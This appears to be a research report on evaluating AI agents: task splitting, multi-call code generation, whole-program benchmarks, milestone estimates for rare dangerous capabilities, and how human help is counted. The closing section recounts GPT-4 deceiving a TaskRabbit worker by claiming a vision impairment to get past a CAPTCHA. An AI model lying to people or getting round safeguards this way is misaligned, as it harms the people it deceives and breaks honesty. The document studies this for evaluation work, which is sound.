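Splitting barely helped three OLMo-2 models, which reached only 4–6%. On chains of two function calls, it lowered their accuracy from 43–72% to 37–59%. They could evaluate a single function at least 88% of the time, so they should have gotten two calls in a row right about 77% of the time or more. The most likely explanation is that they had trouble using a value returned by an earlier call, which the one-call version doesn't test.

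For each model, the researchers also found the longest chain it could handle in one call at least 80% of the time. For four of the models, this was two or three functions. When chains of eight were split into calls of that size, the models solved 24–51% of them, compared with 43–99% with one function per call. Errors accumulating across calls explain the difference, since four calls that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 41% of the time.

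Let q_D be the probability that a call with D levels succeeds. If calls fail independently, a task with d levels succeeds with probability q_D^(d/D), so the best depth is the one with the highest q_D^(1/D). For example, an 80% success rate on two-level calls is equivalent to about 89% per level, so one level per call is better if the model gets single levels right more often than that.

The smallest calls aren't always best, however. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on nested plans and limited each call to depths the model had seen in training. Models trained on plans up to two levels deep needed about 21 calls for plans too deep for one call. Models trained on up to eight levels needed fewer than five, even though their test plans went deeper. Where the models had mastered their training depths, splitting solved at least 98.7% of these deep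 plans on average, compared with at most 4% in one call. The depth a single call could handle depended on the training data and didn't vary systematically with the number of layers, which ranged from 2 to 12. Each call can therefore be as large as the model can get right almost every time, but an 80% success rate per call is too low for a long series.

In both experiments, an ordinary program split the task using only its nesting, which is easy when brackets or function names mark the levels. Many tasks have no such markings, and whether splitting them helps depends on the properties below.

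| Property of the task | Splitting tends to help when | Splitting tends to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| State to pass on | The next call needs only a short, exact state, such as the positions of the disks | The next call needs most of the earlier material, or the model can't use what it receives, as with OLMo-2 |
| Checks on the parts | A program can reject a faulty part before later calls build on it | Faults show up only in the finished whole |
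| Independence of errors | Mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, and the right answer is the most common one at every step | The model repeats the same mistake at a few hard steps, so a vote confirms it |
| Links between distant parts | Each worker can do its part alone and report it briefly, as in the search for a number | The answer depends on clues scattered across many parts, as with the masked character |

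## How is long code written in segments and joined?

Suppose the lending-library program grows to 20,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, that is 200,000 tokens, more than Claude Fable 5.1 can return in one response, so the model has to write the program over several calls. Tests can check each part separately, but the parts also have to work together.

### From specification to repair

The first step is to specify what the program must do, for example charge 20 pence a day for a late book. The second is to define the interfaces between the modules (files or groups of files that each do one job). An interface lists the functions a module offers to the others, what each function expects and what it returns. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give agents both kinds of document for a whole product. One requirement is that users of a file reader can replace the routine that converts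 decimal numbers without affecting how whole numbers are converted. The interface document gives the exact names of the function and the argument that accepts the replacement.

The model can now write each module in a separate call. Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, express the difference from one-pass generation in terms of probabilities. Let D be the plan, including the interfaces, and I₁ to I_n the code of the n modules. In one pass, each module can depend on all the earlier ones:

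P(I₁, …, I_n | D) = P(I₁ | D) · P(I₂ | I₁, D) · … · P(I_n | I₁, …, I_n₋₁, D).

In separate calls, each module depends only on the plan:

P(I₁, …, I_n | D) = P(I₁ | D) · P(I₂ | D) · … · P(I_n | D).

Anything that has to match between two modules must therefore be in D. Otherwise, the model fills it in separately in each call, and the results can differ.

Suppose the library's contract says that a function returns the amount a member owes, but doesn't give the unit. One call writes the fines module to work in pence. Its test checks that returning a book three days late gives a fine of 60, and it passes. Another call writes the loans module to work in pounds and refuse a loan to anyone who owes more than £5. When the loans module is tested, the real fines module doesn't exist yet, so the test uses a stand-in that returns 4.50 for one member and 6.00 for another. Only the first member is allowed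 to borrow, so this test passes too. In the joined program, a member who owes 20 pence can't borrow a book, because the loans module treats the 20 as £20. Nothing crashes, and both modules still pass their own tests. Dates can cause the same trouble if one module writes 3 April as 03/04 and another reads it as 4 March.

A test of the joined program would find this fault by returning a book a day late and then trying to borrow another. If the model fixes it by switching the fines module to pounds, a receipts module written for pence will print the wrong amounts. It is safer to add the unit to the contract, correct every module that doesn't follow it and run all the tests again.

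*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes a gap between modules in an interpreter that GPT-5.6 Sol built for the programming language Lua. A main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent, a separate agent that has its own conversation but works on the same files. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. A single agent that wrote everything in one file passed 76 tests that the main agent and its subagents failed, and 69 of those tests depended on that access.

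Repairs can also break code that used to work. In a compiler for the language Solidity, the main agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and missed the problem. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 breaks in team runs to edits in code that every input passes through. In 14 of them, the agent likewise tested its edit, but not on any input that the edit now rejected.

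### Three ways to organise the calls

The simplest method is to continue a cut-off file. When a response reaches the output limit, the scaffold sends the unfinished file back to the model, asks for the rest and appends it. The model can see everything it has written, so a contract is less necessary. But this method only addresses the output limit. No test runs until the file is complete, early mistakes stay in the context window, and the model may repeat or drop a line where the two pieces meet.

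A second arrangement starts from a fixed outline of functions. Parsel (2023), which Decugis and colleagues build on, has a model break a problem into functions and then write each one separately. An ordinary program can then recombine several versions of each function. With six functions and eight versions of each, 49 calls (one for the outline and 48 for the functions) give 8⁶ = 262,144 programs to test. For long prose, AgentWrite, part of the 2024 LongWriter project, had a model plan the paragraphs, with a length for each, and then write them in order. *RepoZero* (2026) names two systems, CodeS and RPG, that sketch a whole repository (the complete set of files for a piece of software) before filling in the code. The weakness of all these methods is that the outline comes before any code exists. If it leaves out something the functions need, writing more versions of them won't help.

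An agent can change its outline as it goes. It plans, writes files, runs them, reads the errors and edits the code, often over hundreds of calls. But it can also choose not to split the work. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tracked how agents' code grew during each run. In the median run, GPT-5.4 wrote at least 96% of its final code in a single turn, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 44% in its largest turn. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task, and Sonnet 4.6 used 868. An agent's score can therefore come close to measuring how well the model writes a program in one pass with tools.

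METR's elicitation guidelines use the term "tradeoff" for a habit that evaluators can easily correct on one task but perhaps not on all tasks at once. One example is writing a large block of code in one go instead of building and testing it in steps. Evaluators may correct such failures even during the scored test.

### Benchmarks for building whole programs

Several benchmarks from 2026 have agents build complete programs from scratch. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, and ProgramBench both ask an agent to rebuild an existing program without its source code. Zero2Repo gives the agent written documents instead. All three count a task as solved only if the result passes every test.

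| Benchmark | What the agent receives | How it can check its work |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, 200 programs | Documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read | Compare outputs with the original program |
| MirrorCode, 25 programs | Documentation, a runnable copy and example tests | Compare outputs, or run a tool that scores its code on the visible tests |
| Zero2Repo, 17 programs | Requirements and an interface contract | Write its own tests from the documents |

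None of the benchmarks specifies how the agent should divide the program internally. The interface contract in Zero2Repo covers only what users of the finished product see. A runnable original does help a lot with checking, because the agent can run it on any input to get the right answer, but most new software has no such original.

When ProgramBench appeared in May 2026, none of nine models solved any task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. Scores have risen quickly since. By November, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed an average of 79.5% of the hidden tests on 30 randomly chosen programs, according to Lyu and colleagues. That average doesn't show how many programs the agent solved, because an agent can pass most of the tests on every program without solving any.

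The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led on MirrorCode at launch with 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly they failed the task. The models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did. Epoch AI still can't rule out that memorisation helped.

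Each attempt on the current MirrorCode leaderboard can use up to ten billion tokens and seven days. When the context window fills up, the scaffold compresses old text so that the agent can continue. The agent also has tools and checks, but it gets no human help during the run.

On Zero2Repo, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, with a two-hour limit per task. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, 172 of 306 runs failed and scored zero. Of these, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, including one that failed only one test out of 388. Another 51 never got a complete result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything.

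Repairing nearly correct code can take far fewer tokens than starting again. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), a study of short programs for AI chips, an agent that repaired such code used about 28 million tokens per success, while writing the code afresh took about 208 million. Both figures include text that the model reread. The repair agent started with code that was almost right, so the figures don't compare two ways of writing a program from scratch.

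### Does splitting help on an equal budget?

Few studies compare writing code in one pass with writing it in parts while using the same model and the same number of tokens. The closest studies either use short programs or compare agents that all work over many calls.

Decugis and colleagues trained versions of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to solve programming-contest problems by writing either whole programs or separate functions, and compared them at equal token budgets. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one program generated within the budget was correct.

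| Tokens per problem | Whole programs | Separate functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 48% |

Splitting did worse on small budgets and better on large ones, where recombining the functions produced many more programs to test. The advantage was modest, and another way of training the model on whole programs reached 46% with the largest budget. Splitting also relied on hidden tests to identify a correct program and on special training. When an off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 8B wrote separate functions, its success rate on another set of contest problems fell from 26.6% to 14.5% with the same number of tokens. Even the trained models drifted towards outlines with fewer functions, and an outline with only one function amounts to writing the whole program at once.

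For large programs, the best evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to subagents. Both worked over many calls, so the comparison tests parallel work rather than splitting itself. On 30 random ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 76.2% of the tests alone and 77.4% with subagents, at 3.2 times the cost. On 30 Python libraries from another benchmark, NL2Repo, the scores were 67.7% and 70.6%, at 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well. The gains are also small compared with the noise, since two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average.

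Joining the modules takes time, which delays results when only the whole program is tested. NL2Repo tests each module separately, and after five minutes the agents with subagents had passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for the single agent. ProgramBench tests only the whole program, so no test passes until an agent writes the file that connects the modules. With subagents, this happened after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for the single agent, and the early lead disappeared.

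Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but perhaps mainly because they led to more checking. On 16 hard programs, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points. A single agent gained 6.7 points from an added instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code. The median gains were 4.9 points from subagents and 1.3 from the instruction, so the instruction seems to have helped a lot on a few programs and little on most. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for longer before stopping, the average gain from subagents shrank to 2.8 points and the instruction didn't help.

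Other studies differ on when teams help. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also found that teams beat single agents on ProgramBench at a higher cost, but the largest gains were on easy tasks. In *TeamBench* (2026), teams rarely beat single agents on average, and the agents that checked the work accepted many failing submissions.

Working in rounds may be more promising than working in parallel. *ProgramGym* (2026) compares Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with a scaffold that revises a program in separate rounds. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code passed 35% of ProgramBench tests, while the scaffold that works in rounds passed 56% and used fewer tokens. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, so the rounds may not explain the whole gain.

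### A C compiler by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a much larger build. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access wrote a compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

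Each agent ran in a loop, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces and choose what to do next. No main agent divided the work. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with the other agents' and released the task. A new session then began with an empty context window, so the agents also had to keep progress notes for later sessions.

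The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents generated 140 million tokens, while the finished code contains about one million, assuming ten tokens a line. The rest would include reasoning, commands, notes and code they later replaced.

This way of dividing the work stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Earlier, each agent could pick a different one of hundreds of failing tests, but the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, and the program could narrow it down further. This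 let the agents work on different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took an extra search.

Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. The agents never made the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors small enough, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and the demonstration used GCC's.

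Nobody steered the agents while they worked, but Carlini supplied a great deal between runs:

- the goals and some of the design, including the form in which the compiler represents a program internally
- high-quality test suites, and new tests aimed at mistakes the agents kept making
- automatic checks to stop new code from breaking old code
- the comparison with GCC, which made it possible to split the work on the kernel
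- special roles for some agents, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation

The project is strong evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do with an expert's tests and a working compiler to compare against. It is weaker evidence of the model's ability to organise such a build, because a person worked out how to split the work at the hardest point. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison (2026) takes from the review is that AI automates implementation and so makes design and stewardship more important.

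### Why passing tests can overstate success

All these results depend on automatic tests, which cover only part of what people want from code. In August 2025, METR measured how much such tests leave out, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold attempted each task without seeing the developers' tests.

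The agent's code passed those tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or type problems, two had other quality problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the developers had taken to do the whole task.

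The sample is tiny, the model is old, and the reviewers did not work on the projects, both of which have unusually strict standards. METR points out that many of the faults would be easy to fix individually, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. Such a reminder counts as general help only if the scaffold gives it on every task.

How much the gap matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that has to maintain the code for years needs the documentation and the tests, so a score of 38% greatly overstates how much finished work it would get. A thief who wants to run a harmful program once needs neither, so the test score is more relevant, except in cases like the submission that passed despite a faulty core.

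## Can results on separate stages show how likely the whole task is?

If an agent fails a task in every run, the evaluator learns that success is rare but not how rare. This matters for dangerous tasks, where even one success in a thousand attempts may be too many. An agent that succeeds once in 400 attempts needs 400 runs, on average, to produce its first success, and each run may take hours. Testing the stages separately can give an estimate much sooner, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how the stages fit together.

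### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024 for tasks such as acquiring resources or setting up an agent's own infrastructure. A milestone is an intermediate point that a run is assumed to have to reach before it can finish the task. People choose the milestones and fix their order. For each one, the evaluators start the agent in a prepared state, as if it had already completed everything before, and run it several times to see how often it gets to the next. They then multiply the success rates:

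P(task) = P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · … · P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of reaching the second milestone once the first is complete. The prepared state can come from a solution that a person wrote, as in DeepMind's tests, or from an earlier run in which the agent got that far by itself. The evaluators used the method only when runs of the whole task had produced no success. (Where the agent could not get past a milestone either, an expert chose among its proposed actions, and the evaluators counted the cost of that help in bits.)

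Testing the stages separately saves runs. For example, a version of the library program might have two hard stages, agreeing the interfaces and joining the modules. If an agent completes each stage 5% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 attempts. In 100 runs of the whole task, the agent has a 78% chance of never succeeding, and only about five runs will get far enough to provide any evidence about the second stage. With 100 runs at each stage, the evaluator can expect about five successes at each.

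The variance measures how widely an estimate would scatter if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment. For N runs of a task with success rate p, it is p(1 − p)/N, which comes to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ here. For the product of two independent stage estimates, it is

(p₁² + p₁(1 − p₁)/N) · (p₂² + p₂(1 − p₂)/N) − p₁²p₂²,

or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The variance is roughly 9.5 times lower, and the typical error falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

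This comparison is based on 100 runs at each of two stages costing the same as 100 runs of the whole task, which is fair if a run that fails the first stage continues to the end. If the evaluator can stop such runs as soon as they fail, the same budget covers about 190 runs of the whole task, and the advantage shrinks to a factor of about five.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that using milestones never increases the variance of the estimate, provided that every milestone is necessary for completing the task and each gets as many runs as the whole task would have had. In simulations, the first few milestones produced most of the reduction in variance, and eight did nearly as well as sixteen. The reduction was largest for tasks that the model completes most rarely, where evaluators need it.

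Statisticians have used the same idea, called multilevel splitting, since at least 1951, when it was used to estimate how often particles get through a barrier. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a modern form of it to rare outputs of language models. At each level, a program keeps the samples that score above a threshold, copies them, and varies the copies at random so that they represent everything above the threshold. The milestone method restarts the agent from one written solution or from copies of a few successful runs without varying them, so an unusual starting point can distort every later rate.

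### When is it right to multiply?

If all the rates come from the same runs of the whole task, multiplying them always gives the right answer. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs complete the first stage and 10 of those 40 complete the second. Then 40% times 25% is 10%, which is the share of runs that complete both stages. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for navigation between buildings, points out that this is just counting and doesn't assume the stages are independent.

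The milestone method replaces the 25% with a rate measured from a prepared state. The product is then right only if the agent does as well from that state as it does, on average, from the states it reaches itself. Evaluators who ignore this condition can overestimate or underestimate the true rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the true rate is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if each succeeds only when the other fails.

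A stronger condition guarantees a minimum success rate for the whole task. If an agent completes each of four stages at least 99% of the time from every correct state in which it could enter that stage, it completes all four at least 96% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the general rule and warns that an average success rate on stand-alone inputs does not meet this condition, because the earlier stages may produce harder inputs.

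Tower of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues set it up, is about as well suited to testing in separate stages as a task can be, because a position is the same whether a person or a previous model call supplies it. But an agent halfway through a software project has files, notes and an incomplete memory of earlier decisions, and nobody can accurately recreate all of that for a test that starts at that point.

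### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on tasks that agents could do often enough to measure the true success rate. They chose ten in which each stage needs the result of the previous one. GPT-4o attempted six of them and the older GPT-3.5 four. The agents could use a terminal and run Python code, with up to 30 messages per run and 1,024 tokens per response. No person helped during the runs, but even for runs of the whole task, people had outlined the solution in the prompt by specifying which intermediate results the agent should submit and when.

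The researchers ran each whole task and each stage 100 times. They started later stages from randomly chosen runs in which the agent had completed the previous stage, carrying over the text of the run and the number of messages left. They graded whole-task runs under two rules. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate result and the final answer correctly and in order. Under the other, only the final answer counted.

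| Task | Stages | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Every stage right, in order | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it, change it again | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 2 | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Time to run to the Moon at a marathon runner's pace | 2 | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Write a number-sequence script and use its output twice | 3 | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
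| Work out who gave no gift at a gift exchange | 3 | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 5 | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 2 | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Find a Fibonacci number and use it twice | 3 | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

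The method worked well under the strict rule, where the measured rate was inside the estimate's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was above the interval on seven. Chance could explain two of those seven, which were narrow misses, since a rate measured over 100 runs is easily off by four points or more. Others were far too large to be chance. On the puzzle trail, for example, the agent got the right answer in 79% of runs, about twice the estimate.

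### Why the estimates were too low

Both grading rules applied to the same runs, so the difference between the last two columns comes from runs that got the right answer without passing every milestone in order. On the freon task, 33 of 100 runs did this.

Results on separate stages can give a misleading picture of how likely a model is to complete the whole task. In one problem, the researchers expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour. In another, a stage had only twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier stage still had a one-in-twelve chance of guessing correctly. Some agents completed a stage but then forgot to submit the result or submitted it in the wrong format. Other tasks have no natural order. An agent debugging a large program can fix the faults in many different orders, and one of DeepMind's tasks put signing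 up for an online service before installing software, although either could come first.

An agent can also fail a stage and fix its errors later. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on problems in scientific imaging, first on the plan and the separate code modules, then on the whole task with a scaffold that showed the agent its errors and let it revise. When the plan was sound but the modules had failed their tests, the agent still completed 8 of 22 tasks. If working modules had been a necessary milestone, it would have completed none. Even when it had got both the plan and the modules right, the agent completed only 5 of 7 tasks.

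The choice of prepared state can also change an estimate greatly, by a factor of about forty for the first task in the table. The agent passed the first stage in only seven of 100 runs, and all seven solutions were poor. Starting from these, it hardly ever passed the second stage, which led to the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second stage from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%, but this came from a single success in 100 runs. That is compatible with both estimates, so the experiment can't show which starting point was better.

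The direction of the error depends on where each stage's starting state comes from. If the starting states come from the agent's own runs, the product of the stages' success rates estimates how often the agent finishes by the planned route. The agent may also finish by other routes, so apart from random error the product is a lower bound on its overall success rate. If a person wrote the starting states, the product may not be a lower bound, because a tidy solution to one stage can make the next easier and an unfamiliar one can make it harder. Safety evaluators usually want an upper bound, which this method provides only when no other route exists. DeepMind's task of creating a Bitcoin wallet comes close to meeting that condition, since it is hard to see how an agent could generate an address before it has a wallet, or a wallet before it has the software.

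The method is meant for rare successes, but in this test the agent succeeded at least a quarter of the time on nine of the ten tasks. The estimate for the tenth was the worst in relative terms, at 0.1% against a measured 3%, and that 3% rests on three successes. Milestones remain almost untested at success rates of one in 10,000, where evaluators would most like to use them.

Checking stages automatically also involves a trade-off, because the evaluator has to tell the agent what to submit at each point, which gives away part of the plan. For a task such as designing a biological experiment, planning may be the hardest part.

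### What do failures at every stage show?

The most common hope for a dangerous-capability test is that the agent fails everything. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call a record with no success at any milestone a clean sheet, and ask how much reassurance it offers about an agent that keeps trying. Their answer depends mainly on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

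Suppose an agent has 100 attempts at a four-stage task, where each attempt is one try at one stage and succeeds with probability p = 0.001. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must succeed four times in a row to finish. That streak can end at any attempt from the fourth to the hundredth, which gives 97 possibilities, each with probability p⁴, or one in a trillion. If the agent instead keeps every stage it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among the 100 attempts, and there are 3.9 million ways to choose those four.

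| What a failure erases | Ways to finish within 100 attempts | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 97 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| Progress since a save point after the second stage | 4,753 | about 5 in a billion |
| Nothing except the attempt itself | 3,921,225 | about 4 in a million |

Suppose a task has k stages, the model gets B attempts in total, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p. If a failure erases all progress, the chance of completing the whole task is approximately B·p^k, so doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance. If a failure erases nothing, the chance is approximately (Bp)^k/k!, so with four stages, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the chance by sixteen. Both approximations hold as long as success remains rare.

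Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to results DeepMind had published. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Using a different statistical method, DeepMind had calculated an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 for the success rate of a single complete trial. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

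The calculation starts with the success rates that are still plausible after forty failures, ten at each of four stages. Ten failures at a single stage would be consistent with a success rate of up to 31% there, but all four stages are unlikely to have rates that high. If they share the same rate p, the probability of forty failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which drops to 2.5% when p is 8.8%. An agent with that rate would get through all four stages without a failure once in about 16,600 tries. If failures erase all progress, its chance of completing the task therefore stays below 1% for 169 attempts, which a computer search extended to 185. The chance stays below 1% for only ten attempts if failures erase nothing.

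More test runs help much less in the second case:

| Failed runs at each of four stages | Attempts covered if failures erase everything | Attempts covered if failures erase nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Which column applies depends on the task and the scaffold. An intruder whose account gets locked after a mistake may have to start again. A coding agent normally keeps its files, and the agents that built Carlini's C compiler left notes and finished code for the next session. For agents of this kind, the right-hand column is usually more accurate, and ten failed runs per stage are very weak evidence that a user willing to try a few dozen times would fail.

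Even the ten attempts depend on an assumption that cannot be checked from the test runs. The agent's success rate from each prepared state must be at least as high as its chance of success at that stage in real use, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. It can fail because the agent reaches better starting points than the prepared ones, or because it learns from its failures. Their model also excludes alternative routes, which were the main problem in the ten-task test.

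The assumption can also fail if the attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that one prompt in twenty makes an agent succeed at every stage, while all other prompts make it fail. An evaluator who uses a fresh prompt for each test run finds a success rate of 5% at each of two stages, which suggests a 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts. But a user who finds the right prompt at the first stage will keep it for the second, so the true chance is 5%. A determined user will also search for such prompts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their reanalysis as a conditional calculation, so it does not show that 169 or ten attempts would be safe for either Gemini model.

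### Runs that never reach the skill being tested

Results by stage are more reliable when evaluators use them to find out why whole runs fail. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built security tasks for this purpose in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. In the main task, an agent has to find a generated value on a small network of services, carry out 2, 8 or 20 required actions, and then use the value to get the final result. The task is meant to test whether the agent can retain information and use it later. The agents worked in a fixed scaffold with a command line, a limit of 90 commands and no human help.

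Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only five of 15 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. Flash found the value in only six runs and succeeded in five of those, so its final score alone makes it seem worse at reusing information than it was in those six runs. The other nine runs contain no evidence about reuse, because the agent had nothing to reuse.

A second task could have misled evaluators in the same way. Flash succeeded in four of five short runs and two of five long ones. It found the secret in all five long runs and reused it correctly in two. The other three failed at an extra search that only the long version required, so the lower success rate doesn't show that Flash forgot the secret over the longer stretch. A third task was meant to compare how agents react when a retry gives a second unclear result, but no agent got that far in 20 runs. *I2O2I-Nav* states that the success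 rate at a stage no run reaches is undefined. Recording it as zero would wrongly suggest that agents had reached the stage and failed.

Six runs are too few to establish what Flash can do, and they might have been unusually easy. Shao and colleagues found a possible explanation for the failures in the transcripts and then tested it. In runs where it never found the value, Flash had kept trying to log in to one service over SSH, a protocol for remote access, instead of looking through the web services where the information was. The researchers generated 92 new versions of the task with eight required actions and ran each version three times. In one run, the agent received a hint after its second command about which services used the web protocol and which used SSH. In another, it received a message of the same length with no useful content, and in the third it received nothing.

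| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, with the hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Found the value, with the empty message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Completed the task, with the hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task, with the empty message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task after finding the value, all conditions | 97.6% | 36.1% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the hint removed most of the failures. Of the 88 runs that had the hint and found the value, 86 succeeded, so the earlier successes did not depend on a few easy cases. This is good evidence that the model could reuse the information but had trouble finding it. The 94.3% is still an aided result, since a person had worked out what the agent was missing and told it. The unaided success rate comes from runs with no message or an empty one.

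The researchers fixed the design before repeating the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the result reversed. The newer model nearly always found the value without the hint, and found it less often with the hint. After finding the value, it failed to complete the task in almost two thirds of runs. Shao and colleagues did not establish why. The scaffold and its limits, including a cap of 1,024 tokens per response, were set up for the older model and may have caused some of the newer model's failures. An evaluator who relied on the diagnosis from Gemini 2.5 Flash would have helped the newer model at a stage where it didn't need help and missed the stage where it was failing.

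## How is help from people counted?

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, included a short exchange that became famous. GPT-4 had hired a worker through the errand site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The evaluators, whose team later became METR, then published *The TaskRabbit example*, which reproduces most of the transcript. It shows that people helped the model in three ways:

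- They suggested the plan. In the prompt, they wrote that the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use 2Captcha (a service that solves them for a fee), and that its task was to hire a person to open an account there. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it.
- They acted as the browser. The model had no browsing tool yet, so a researcher typed and clicked as it asked, then described each page to it in text. The researcher was fairly forgiving when a command was ambiguous.
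- They replaced one step of its reasoning. The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA, and the model planned to delegate this to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted that step and wrote instead that the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but its worker could.

The model wrote the job advertisement, chose the worker and sent the messages, and nobody suggested the lie. Just before lying, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. By the time it returned to the login page with the worker's answer, the CAPTCHA had expired, perhaps because using a person as the browser was slow. The researcher did not want to trouble the worker again and stopped the run, so the model never got into the account.

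How much the help matters depends on the claim being made. The run shows that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie when a person's question got in its way, although the researchers had already given it a false name to use. Because people twice supplied the idea for getting past the CAPTCHA, the run doesn't show that GPT-4 could have worked that out itself. METR's later protocol treats help that a system obtains by its own efforts as part of what the system can do, so hiring and directing a worker would count as part of the model's ability. In this run, though, even the decision to hire someone came from the prompt.

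### When an agent gets stuck

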